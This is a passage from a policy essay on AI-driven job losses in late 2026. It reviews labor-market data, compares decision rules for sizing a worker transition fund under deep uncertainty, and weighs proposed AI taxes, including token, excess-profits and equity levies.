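Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its September and October figures by a total of 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), which covers the jobs report released on December 4. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), monthly changes smaller than about 122,000 are not statistically significant in the employer survey, so nobody can confidently tell a loss of 6,000 from a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weakness to high interest rates and inflation.

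Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Labor force participation fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the same year, according to bureau figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The share of adults with a job also fell slightly, from about 59.7 to 59.3 percent, so the lower unemployment rate reflects fewer people looking for work. Part of the drop in participation came in January, when the bureau updates its population estimates, and an aging population lowers participation every year, so the drop may have nothing to do with AI.

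Layoffs are very low. Lichtenberg reports that the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 in early November, the lowest in the history of the series. In September, employers laid off 1.6 million people, or 1 percent of payrolls, and hired 5.4 million, or 3.4 percent. In Wilkins (2026), *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Dong counts only about 1,200 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in October, fewer than one in a thousand layoffs. Such counts depend on what companies announce, and a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or stay quiet about cuts that AI made possible.

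White-collar work as a whole is holding up. Unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.6 percent in October, and professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information industry, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 jobs from August to October.

Comparisons between more and less exposed workers should be the best evidence, because they remove the effects of interest rates that all workers share. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who co-wrote the scenario paper, found in July that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, the company's AI, than among other workers. He also found softer hiring of young people in exposed jobs, in line with the Stanford results described earlier. Goldman's October comparison of service industries is less reassuring. Industries that use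 more AI now have higher unemployment, and the link is statistically significant, Zhao reports. Their job growth is slightly lower, but that link is not significant. In the most exposed industries, job growth over three months was only about 10,000 below its long-run trend, and hiring to build data centers and other AI facilities roughly offset the shortfall.

Something is probably happening, then, to young applicants and in a few industries. It is too small to show in the national totals.

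### Small effects or late ones

On one reading, AI's effects on jobs are small and will stay manageable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan says the core tasks of a job are shrinking while people spend more time checking and supervising them. McCrory's data fit this account. He found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. In July he said he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

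The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having loyal people around or someone to share the blame. That could slow displacement for a long time. But firms could also cut these staff in a recession, which is when Briggs found that past automation did most of its damage.

The other reading is that the effects are still to come. Goldman's outlook for 2027 has the quiet lasting one more year before displacement starts to matter more. The three scenarios, built by a completely different method, also diverge mostly after 2027, and putting their assumptions into Korinek and colleagues' curves shows why late 2026 is such a bad time to judge:

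| Share of the economy's work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| End of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the end of 2026, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point, on a quantity that nobody measures that precisely. Data showing little disruption are slight evidence against the extreme scenario and almost no evidence for or against the substantial one, which requires few layoffs even at its peak. Someone who gave the extreme scenario a 10% chance last summer therefore has little reason to give it a much lower chance now.

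The combination of weak hiring and record-low layoffs in 2026 fits neither reading well. Technology used to cut jobs mainly through departures and layoffs, as in Goldman's 25 occupations. Interest rates may explain most of the weak hiring, and AI's effect may have barely begun. Or AI may work differently from earlier technologies, with firms absorbing it by not replacing people who leave, in which case record-low layoffs would not be reassuring. I lean toward interest rates for the national figures and toward AI for young workers in exposed jobs, but the data are inconclusive.

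The gap should become easier to see during 2027. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clearer within a year or two which scenario is unfolding. If it is the extreme scenario and this becomes clear at the end of 2027, a government would have about two years before unemployment reached 11.9 percent.

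## Choosing a policy when the odds are unknown

A government that wants a fund in place before the evidence is clear has to choose its size without knowing how many workers AI will displace or how quickly. Some kinds of uncertainty are easier to handle than others.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses faces risk, because it knows roughly how many will burn each year and can set premiums to cover the losses. A transition fund faces uncertainty, because there are no comparable records of earlier economies adopting AI that it could use to estimate job losses.

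Under ambiguity, which lies in between, someone has several candidate sets of odds and little reason to trust one over the others. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls that were either red or black. One held 50 of each color and the other an unknown mixture. People would bet on a color and win $100 if they drew it. Most didn't mind which color they bet on, but for either color they preferred the urn with the known mixture. No set of odds explains this, because anyone who thought red was less likely in the unknown urn should have thought black was more likely there and bet on black from that urn.

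The statistician L. J. Savage set out rules of rational choice, and anyone who follows them acts as though they had definite odds in mind. When Ellsberg pointed out that preferring known odds conflicted with these rules, a number of thoughtful people, Savage included, still wanted to keep their choices. This preference may be weaker than it first looked. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found that assuming equal odds predicted people's bets better than rival rules did, and that dislike of unknown odds was a secondary effect.

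*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-range planning, describes deep uncertainty, a condition worse than ambiguity in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the odds, or the value of different outcomes. Job loss from AI presents all three problems. Economists dispute how fast pay adjusts, there are no agreed odds, and a union and a software firm will value a worker's lost year differently. A legislature has no shared set of odds, even though a single senator may well have private odds consistent with Savage's axioms.

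### The case for averaging

The obvious thing to do with rival forecasts is to average them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Someone can attach a probability to each future.
2. An average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than any single one, because their errors partly cancel.
3. Money left over in one future makes up for money missing in another.
4. So the fund should hold the expected need, which is each future's need multiplied by its probability and added up.

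Any probabilities a planner assigns to the scenarios will be hard to defend. Korinek and colleagues published none for theirs, but a planner could borrow the odds that economists gave the Forecasting Research Institute: 14 percent for rapid AI progress, 47 percent for moderate progress and 39 percent for something slower. Applied to the extreme, substantial and modest scenarios, those odds give an expected rise of about 2.7 million unemployed people, nearly three-quarters of it from the extreme scenario. However, the same economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in their rapid case. Using that figure in place of the extreme scenario's reduces the expected rise to about 1.3 million, even though the odds are unchanged.

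There is good evidence from other fields that errors cancel. As Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, averaged models often beat single ones in weather prediction and machine learning. How much averaging helps depends on how independent the errors are. If each of n forecasts typically misses by σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average typically misses by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

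Averaging nine forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error to a third of σ, the typical error of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine forecasts reduces it only to about three-quarters of σ, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 0.7σ.

Forecasts of AI's effects are probably closer to the correlated case. Korinek and colleagues use the same task-based approach as Acemoglu. They line up their substantial scenario with 2023 forecasts by Goldman's Briggs and by McKinsey, and their extreme scenario partly with Korinek's own earlier work. Averaging all of these counts the same opinion several times, to some extent.

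The idea that surpluses make up for shortfalls seems the weakest part of the argument. An insurer can use premiums from houses that didn't burn to pay for the ones that did, but a country goes through the wave of job loss once, and the surplus it would have had in a mild future cannot pay anyone in a severe one. Harm also tends to rise faster than the shortfall. If ten families in a town lose their income and sell their houses, they will probably find buyers at the usual price, but if a thousand do, prices fall for everyone, shops lose customers and more people lose their jobs.

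Someone who favors averaging can accept this and average the costs across possible futures instead of the needs. This is the standard expected-value rule, which has three main alternatives.

### Four rules and one small table

Suppose a government can build a fund of $20 billion, $100 billion or $200 billion, and that displaced workers will turn out to need one of those same amounts. Every dollar it collects costs a dollar, even if the dollar then sits idle, and every dollar of need that the fund cannot meet does $2 of harm. For a fund of size F and a need of N, the cost is

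C = F + 2 × (N − F) if the fund falls short, and C = F otherwise.

The amounts, in billions of dollars, are invented, and so are the odds of 60, 30 and 10 percent for the mild, middle and severe futures.

| Fund | Cost if mild (need 20) | Cost if middle (need 100) | Cost if severe (need 200) | Expected cost | Worst cost | Largest regret | Futures costing 100 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
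| 20 | 20 | 180 | 380 | **104** | 380 | 180 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 120 | 300 | **100** | **2** |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | **200** | 180 | 0 |

The *highest expected value* rule here means choosing the fund with the lowest expected cost. For each fund size, the planner multiplies the cost in each future by that future's probability and adds the results. The $20 billion fund has the lowest total. The expected need is $62 billion, but a fund of that size would have a higher expected cost, 112, so even a planner who trusts these odds should not size the fund to the expected need.

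The best fund size depends on how much harm each dollar of shortfall does. With these odds, the $20 billion fund is best if that harm is below $2.50, the $100 billion fund if it is between $2.50 and $10, and the $200 billion fund if it is above $10. If the harm jumps from $2 to $10 per dollar once the shortfall passes $80 billion, as it might in the town with a thousand houses for sale, the $100 billion fund is again best.

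Under the best-worst-case rule, the planner ignores probabilities and chooses the fund with the lowest maximum cost. This is the $200 billion fund, which never costs more than $200 billion.

The *smallest maximum regret* rule picks the fund whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a fund costs in a given future and what the cheapest listed fund would have cost there. Here that is the $100 billion fund, whose regret is 80 in the mild future and 100 in the severe one, while each of the others has a regret as high as 180. Lempert and colleagues trace the rule to Savage, who offered it as a rule of thumb for groups with only vague odds.

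The planner sets a standard for what is good enough and chooses the fund that meets it in the most futures. If the standard is a total cost of 100 or less, the $100 billion fund meets it in two futures and the $20 billion fund in one. This is the core of robust decision making, a method that Lempert and colleagues developed and use on a much larger scale. They generate hundreds to millions of scenarios by computer, look for strategies with small regret in most of them when judged by several parties' values, and then search for futures in which the favored strategy fails.

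So planners could justify any of the three funds from the same table. Ellsberg pointed out that theorists usually prescribe the worst-case and regret rules for complete ignorance, and that complete ignorance is rare. Planners know something about AI and jobs, even if they are not very confident in it. As a compromise, he proposed that people weight their best estimate by their confidence in it and give the remaining weight to the worst case. With the table's figures, someone more than 83 percent confident in the odds would build the $20 billion fund, someone less than 56 percent confident would build the $200 billion fund, and anyone in between would build the $100 billion fund.

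### Hard cases

Regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a legislator proposes that the government borrow to buy shares in AI companies. The plan costs 220 in the mild future, where AI disappoints and the shares slump, 150 in the middle one, and 80 in the severe one, where the shares soar. Adding this plan to the list raises the $100 billion fund's regret in the severe future from 100 to 220, and the other funds' regrets change too. The $200 billion fund now has the smallest maximum regret, 180, even though nobody has chosen the share plan and the funds themselves are the same as before. A lobbyist could therefore shift the result by proposing a plan with no chance of passing.

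The choice of fund also depends on how regret is measured. Lempert and colleagues describe relative regret, which divides the gap by the best attainable result, reasoning that a $100 miss means more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. In the mild future, the $100 billion fund costs five times what it needed to, and by this measure the $20 billion fund has the smallest maximum regret.

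If a planner picks the fund with the best worst case, whoever proposes the most extreme future can determine the choice. Suppose an adviser adds a future in which workers need $1 trillion, and a $1 trillion fund to match. The planner then has to choose that fund, because the $200 billion fund could now cost 1,800. If the mild future arrives, the government will have collected fifty times what workers need. The usual defense, considering only plausible futures, requires a judgment about odds, which the rule was meant to avoid.

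Somebody has to choose the threshold for "good enough." In the table, a limit of 50 on total cost favors the $20 billion fund, a limit of 100 the $100 billion fund and a limit of 200 the $200 billion fund. Counting futures also weights each listed future equally, so splitting the mild future into two versions doubles its weight. Lempert and colleagues accept that such judgments are unavoidable and recommend telling decision makers in which futures their chosen strategy does badly. For a public fund, that may be the most useful part of the method, because voters can argue about a specific future more easily than about a probability.

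### Planning to change course

All four rules, as applied so far, assume the government chooses only once. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) argue that a fixed plan, whether "optimal" or "robust", is likely to fail if the future differs from the ones its designers imagined. They worked on flood defense and fresh water in the Rhine Delta, where the pace of climate change is as hard to forecast as the pace of automation.

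In one approach, planners commit to a first step and decide in advance what would make them take another. For each possible action, they estimate its tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its objective. The timing varies by scenario and only has to be roughly right, such as within 40 to 60 years. They then choose signposts, which are measurements to watch, and set a trigger value for each that starts a prepared next action. They check which early steps would rule out later ones. In one illustrative map, one action has to be replaced after about five years, another fails only in one climate scenario, and two others last the full century in every scenario. The cheapest action today can therefore be poor value if it has to be replaced almost at once.

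A transition fund could work the same way. The government collects $20 billion now and passes a law letting it raise more if a trigger is met. Suppose each dollar raised in a hurry costs $1.25, because sudden taxes do more damage. If all the later money arrives in time, the total cost is $20 billion in the mild future, $120 billion in the middle one and $245 billion in the severe one. The largest regret is $45 billion, less than half that of the $100 billion fund. The expected cost falls from $104 billion to about $73 billion. The $200 billion fund still has the better worst case, at $200 billion, and under Ellsberg's compromise someone less than about 26 percent confident in the odds would choose it.

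The flexible plan's advantage depends on early warning. If only half of the extra money arrives in time, the severe future costs about 313 and the regret is 113, which is worse than for the $100 billion fund. Roughly 60 percent has to arrive on time for the flexible plan to have lower regret. This is hard to achieve because job-loss curves with very different ceilings look alike early on, and an earlier trigger would sometimes release money that wasn't needed.

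Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers can pretend to be adaptive as a way to put off hard choices. A promise to tax AI firms later, with no trigger written into law, would be an example. The Pacific longshoremen made a different mistake when they gave up their reserve after five quiet years without having decided in advance what evidence would show that the danger had passed.

Anton Korinek, the lead author of the three scenarios, has given governments much the same advice for several years. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023) set out three possibilities: business as usual, AI that can do all human work within 20 years, and AI that can do so within five. He put the chance of each above 10 percent and urged governments to stress-test their policies against all three. Knowing only that each chance is above 10 percent is enough reason to plan for every scenario,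 but not enough to calculate an expected cost. In 2025 he helped write a report for the G7 governments, and in an interview about it, UVA Today's *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), he hoped for "robust strategies that work for multiple different scenarios."

Someone has to define "work", as with "good enough", by deciding how bad an outcome may get before the strategy has failed. Korinek is more specific about how to adapt. He would track AI's technical progress, investment and adoption as well as the job market. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) adds financial markets, whose prices are noisy but reflect expectations about the future. One possible first step he suggests is a small basic income that governments could increase if needed.

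Starting with a small payment to every adult would get the payment system running before a crisis, which is valuable. But a first step should cost little if job loss turns out to be mild. Even $50 a month for each of 260 million American adults would cost about $156 billion a year, and most of it would go to people whose jobs AI never affects. A fund that pays only displaced workers could start much smaller, provided the government already has the legal power to collect more money.

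## Automation profits as the source of money

A government that plans to collect more money if job losses grow needs a source that grows too. Most current proposals would use automation profits, the gains from having machines do work that people did, but those gains do not all end up in one place.

### Who ends up with the gains

Suppose an insurer spends $900,000 a year on ten claims clerks, including taxes and benefits, and replaces them with an AI service that costs $300,000. At first the insurer keeps the $600,000 it saves. If rival insurers buy the same service, they will probably compete by cutting premiums, and after a few years policyholders may receive most of the saving. If only one developer's AI can do the work, the developer can raise its price toward $900,000 and take the saving. If computing power is scarce, the developer may have to pay much of that saving to the companies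 that make chips and run data centers.

So far the chip makers have done best. A news report from late 2025, which the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership* reprints, noted that few large technology companies other than chip makers such as Nvidia were making a profit from AI. The computer scientist Leonard Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, wrote in June that the leading developers were still losing money and did not expect consistent profits until about 2029 or 2030. Investors have not waited. Seven big technology companies with large AI investments now make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from just over a fifth in 2022, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

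Existing taxes collect some of the gains, but less than they collected on the clerks' jobs. Wossnig estimates that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, so the ten jobs brought in about $300,000 a year. The 21 percent American corporate tax on the insurer's extra $600,000 comes to $126,000. If competition forces the insurer to pass the savings on to policyholders, it has no extra profit to tax. The government recovers some of the loss if the clerks find other jobs. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn that governments have built hoped-for AI revenue into their plans without allowing for this gap.

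### Taxing excess profits

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the options by who would pay, from data center owners to employers, and recommends none over the others.

An excess-profits tax exempts an ordinary return on what a firm has invested and taxes the rest. If a developer has invested $100 billion and the law treats 8 percent as an ordinary return, $12 billion of a $20 billion profit is taxable. In principle this does little to discourage investment, since projects that earn only an ordinary return aren't taxed. But firms would exaggerate what they had invested or book their profits in low-tax countries. A developer that is still losing money would owe nothing, even if its customers were cutting many jobs.

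Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona included such a tax in the AI Horizon Fund bill he introduced in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill would also tax digital advertising revenue and AI use. The Treasury would provide the first $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. Among other things, the money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. The bill had no co-sponsors, and Kelly's office did not say how much the taxes would raise.

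Kelly's mix of taxes would bring in money from the first year, even if AI took years to become profitable, because it includes a tax on digital advertising, which is already very profitable. But revenue from that tax would depend on how much companies spend on ads, which has little to do with how many people AI displaces. The $30 billion is in effect a loan against future taxes. It would pay 1.25 million people $2,000 a month for a year, after which the fund would depend on tax revenue.

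### Taxing AI use and automated work

Developers measure AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. Common Dreams (2026) reported that in May 2026 Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large technology companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process for AI. The money would go into a state wealth fund and help pay for guaranteed jobs for people displaced by AI.

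A fixed tax per token takes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper. Wossnig summarizes an argument by one critic, Dave Friedman, who points out that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens is 1 percent of a $10 price, but 200 percent if the price falls to 5 cents a year later. Lawmakers could keep cutting the tax, but they would be guessing at the right rate. Developers also decide how to split text into tokens, so they could lower the count without changing what the model does.

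The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced in August, avoids the first problem by taxing value instead of quantity. Companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or lower, as it is now, and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. If taxable revenue were $200 billion, the 3 percent rate would raise $6 billion, enough to pay 250,000 people $2,000 a month for a year. The bill would use the money to create jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care.

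Developers would probably pass much of a use tax on to customers. Some customers would use less AI, and others would turn to foreign providers or run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), his bill would make a company that deploys an open-weight model pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax inspectors would then have to establish why a firm had cut staff, which was hard even in Armour's meatpacking plants, where the committee knew the workers.

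Other Democrats would tax the hardware. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxes based partly on data centers' energy use. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax, with some of the proceeds going to displaced workers, and in October he unveiled a wider set of plans, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Companies could not avoid taxes on data centers by redefining a token, but they could build new data centers abroad.

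A levy on automated work would instead charge employers for using machines in place of people. *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (Cabili, 2026) reports that OpenAI included such charges in a policy blueprint it published in April. Bill Gates wants to tax both robots and tokens because he says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10 percent levy on token charges, close to the employer payroll tax rate, with the money reserved for displaced workers.

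The difficulty is deciding what counts as automated work. If the law counts eliminated jobs, an established insurer that replaces ten clerks pays, while a new insurer that never hired any clerks pays nothing and can undercut it. If the law counts every use of AI, the levy also falls on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses and lays none of them off.

### Taking or receiving shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, of 50 percent of the shares of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part, and a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares.

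Taking shares in a company has two advantages over taxing its profits. It costs a loss-making company no cash, and it gives the government a claim on profits that investors expect but the company has not yet earned. The government could hold that claim before workers lose their jobs.

The fund proposed in Sanders's bill would have difficulty turning its AI company shares into money for displaced workers. It could not sell the shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, so the bill's 5 percent yearly payout would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts typical cash payouts by technology companies at roughly a tenth of that rate. At 0.5 percent, a $7 trillion fund would pay out $35 billion a year. That is enough to pay $2,000 a month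 to nearly 1.5 million people, but if it were divided among the whole population, each person would get about $100 a year, far short of the $1,000 Sanders expects.

Companies would have strong reasons to avoid the tax. A developer with $199 million in sales would owe nothing and one with $200 million would owe half its shares, so some would stop growing just below the threshold or split up. The rules in the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would still tax a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders stayed the same, but they would not stop a founder from starting abroad. The penalty for not handing over the shares would be trivial for companies of this size. It is $1 million on top of the shares owed, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

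OpenAI's blueprint proposes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance. The fund would own stakes in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and every American would share in the gains. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated having leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a national fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Cameron cites a later news report that Altman had rejected such a plan in private. A voluntary scheme invites this kind of wavering because a company that gives alone bears the cost while its rivals keep their shares. Companies may also want something in return. Zuckerman suspects that a government holding their shares would be slower to regulate them or to let competitors in.

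The White House has shown interest in the idea but has not adopted it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump spoke in June of making the public a partner in the AI boom. Asked about a national stake in an October interview with TIME, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." His administration already holds stakes in as many as 30 companies, including the chip maker Intel, but these are separate holdings. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no federal wealth fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. In Congress, Sanders's bill still had no co-sponsors in late September.

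### Does the money insure itself?

Supporters of these taxes often argue that the revenue will match the need. If AI replaces millions of workers, its owners will be rich enough to support them, and if it doesn't, the taxes will raise little money but little will be needed. The computer scientist Serena Booth said of Casar's bill that if the industry's forecasts are wrong, "this proposed tax will raise little revenue."

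Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 allow a rough test. In the extreme scenario, output is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 54.8 percent, so capital income is 81 percent higher (1.324 × 54.8 / 40 = 1.81). The table assumes that the economy would produce $30 trillion a year without AI and that a fund pays each additional unemployed person $2,000 a month.

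| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income, compared with no AI | +3% | +19% | +81% |
| Extra capital income a year | $0.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $9.8 trillion |
| Additional unemployed people | 0.2 million | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| Yearly cost of payments | $5 billion | $34 billion | $336 billion |
| Cost as a share of extra capital income | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

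The claim holds up fairly well here, since even in the extreme scenario the payments take only about 3.4 percent of the extra capital income. But the cost grows about 70-fold from the modest scenario to the extreme one, while the extra income grows only 26-fold. A 1.3 percent tax on that income would just cover the payments in the modest scenario, but less than two-fifths of them in the extreme one. The tax rate therefore has to rise with unemployment, as it would under Casar's bill, or start higher than the modest scenario requires.

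These shares also assume that the government can tax every dollar of extra capital income, including landlords' rising rents and the money data center owners spend replacing worn-out chips. If only a tenth of that income reached AI companies as taxable profit, the tax rate on that profit would have to be 34 percent in the extreme scenario. The payments also leave out people who find new work at much lower pay.

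"So-so" automation eliminates many jobs but saves little money, so it leaves little profit to pay for a transition fund. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats job displacement and a higher capital share as separate possibilities when projecting the federal debt, which seems right.

### When profits and job losses come apart

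Even if AI developers eventually make large profits, the money may come too late to help displaced workers. Dario Amodei's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment covered 2026 to 2030, and developers expect steady profits only at the end of that period. Until then, the companies that use AI may be the ones profiting, and a tax aimed at developers would miss those profits. American companies can also deduct past losses from later profits, which delays tax revenue further.

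Share prices move sooner because investors buy on expectations, but they also move for many other reasons. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, 2026. They rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If Sanders's fund had held half the company, its stake would have risen from less than $750 billion to nearly $1.1 trillion in under two weeks. That gain is about as large as the yearly cost of payments in the extreme scenario, and nothing in the labor market had changed to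 explain it.

Competition can eliminate the profits from automation even as workers lose their jobs. Chinese developers already give away strong open-weight models, and if free models become good enough to replace office workers, no developer can charge much for that work. Customers would gain from lower prices, but a fund that depended on developers' profits would raise very little.

Profits may also arise in another country. Wossnig simulated a British economy in which foreign companies supply the AI and charge British firms a licence fee. If untaxed, the fee moved about 13 percent of national output abroad each year. Corporate tax raised almost nothing from the fee because firms deduct it as a cost. A 15 percent tax on income from robots raised 1.5 percent of output, while a 10 percent levy on AI revenue earned in Britain raised 3.7 percent.

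Wossnig then added unemployment and unemployment benefits to the model. When the government relied on income tax, its finances stayed weak because AI was shrinking the wages it taxed. It could afford the benefits only with taxes that reached the AI companies' profits. When it also taxed AI revenue and the fees leaving the country, it could pay the benefits and build up public wealth worth more than two years of output.

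Wossnig's model assumes that a quarter of the value of cognitive work goes to the AI owner as pure profit and that this profit leaves as a deductible fee, so corporate tax was bound to miss it. Varying that share from 10 to 40 percent did not change which taxes worked best. The model's unemployment rate is much less certain, since it moved by more than 20 percentage points depending on one poorly known number. When Wossnig let companies shift where they book their fees, the combined taxes raised 5.3 percent of output instead of 7.6 percent. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, so it can tax their owners directly through dividends and capital gains, but a tax on American providers alone would push some customers toward foreign ones.

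Every tax on profits would raise less money in a recession. Federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $370 billion in 2007 to $138 billion in 2009, just as layoffs peaked. Most of the jobs lost to past automation disappeared during recessions. Taxes on revenue hold up better because sales fall less than profits. Casar's rising rates would also help the fund, but they would raise taxes on AI companies during a recession.

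Anton Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood would raise the money from a wider base than AI companies. Governments now depend mainly on taxing wages and, to a lesser extent, consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they argue that if AI displaces labor, consumption taxes could become the main source of revenue. A consumption tax falls on whoever spends the gains, whether that is a shareholder or an insurance policyholder with a cheaper premium. It is also much harder for an AI developer to avoid. However, displaced workers would pay it too, and wealthy owners who reinvest their gains could put off paying for decades.

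In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood distinguish final services from productive capital. By that reasoning, a tax on a person's chatbot subscription resembles an ordinary sales tax, while a tax on the AI a factory uses to schedule its machines makes production less efficient. A token tax that exempted business use would avoid that inefficiency, but it would also exempt most of the AI that displaces workers.

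### The critics' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to taxes on AI use because they raise the cost of a technology that makes the economy more productive. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) accepts that governments may need steadier revenue for retraining and transition support, and suggests looking at capital gains, corporate profits and consumption as sources. But ITIF has warned that moving taxes from labor to capital could reduce spending on research. American semiconductor companies, for example, spend about 17.7 percent of their revenue on research.

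The size of the effect matters more than its direction. When Wossnig modeled developers offering less AI as taxes rose, output fell by about a fifth in the long run, although revenue kept rising with the tax rate. He based that response on older studies of business investment, so the figure is an illustration. He tested rates of up to 40 percent, far above a 3 percent tax on revenue. Slower adoption would give displaced workers more time to find other jobs, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of AI.

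The objection is stronger against Sanders's bill. The bill would tax each new company that crosses the $200 million line, so anyone financing a young AI company would expect to lose half of it if it succeeded. A transfer that happened only once would take value from past investment without affecting future decisions. Amodei's own suggestion, a 3 percent tax on revenue from AI use, would leave investors with far more to gain.

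Cameron doubts the $7 trillion valuation, since investors would pay less for companies whose new half-owner wanted the power to slow them down. He also sees a conflict between control and income, because the government would have to sell shares to raise much cash and would lose votes by doing so. Non-voting shares would remove much of this conflict and probably protect the share price, but they would not give the government the control that Sanders considers essential.

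DeHaven worries that the federal government would own companies it also regulates, buys from and can prosecute. He adds that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI developers built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. Liam Byrne (2026), a British member of parliament, gives a narrower answer in *A Piece of the Machine*. He would have Britain take a share of the gains where it provides something scarce, such as power, land or public data, which is closer to how an oil state charges for its oil. Kelly's original roadmap suggested similar charges for large-scale use of power, water and land.

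Holding only AI shares is risky for an ordinary investment fund. Norway invested its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, partly to depend less on oil, whereas a fund full of AI stock would increase dependence on AI. Some concentration is useful for a transition fund, though, because AI shares should be worth most in the futures where AI replaces the most people. But if competition drives down AI developers' profits, the gains will go to the insurers, banks and retailers that cut their staff, and a fund holding only developers' shares would miss them. A fund like the one OpenAI proposed, which would also own shares in those companies, would still have money to pay out.

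## How large the fund should be

Whichever tax supplies the money, the government needs a target for how much to collect. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

need = extra unemployed people × support per person per year × years

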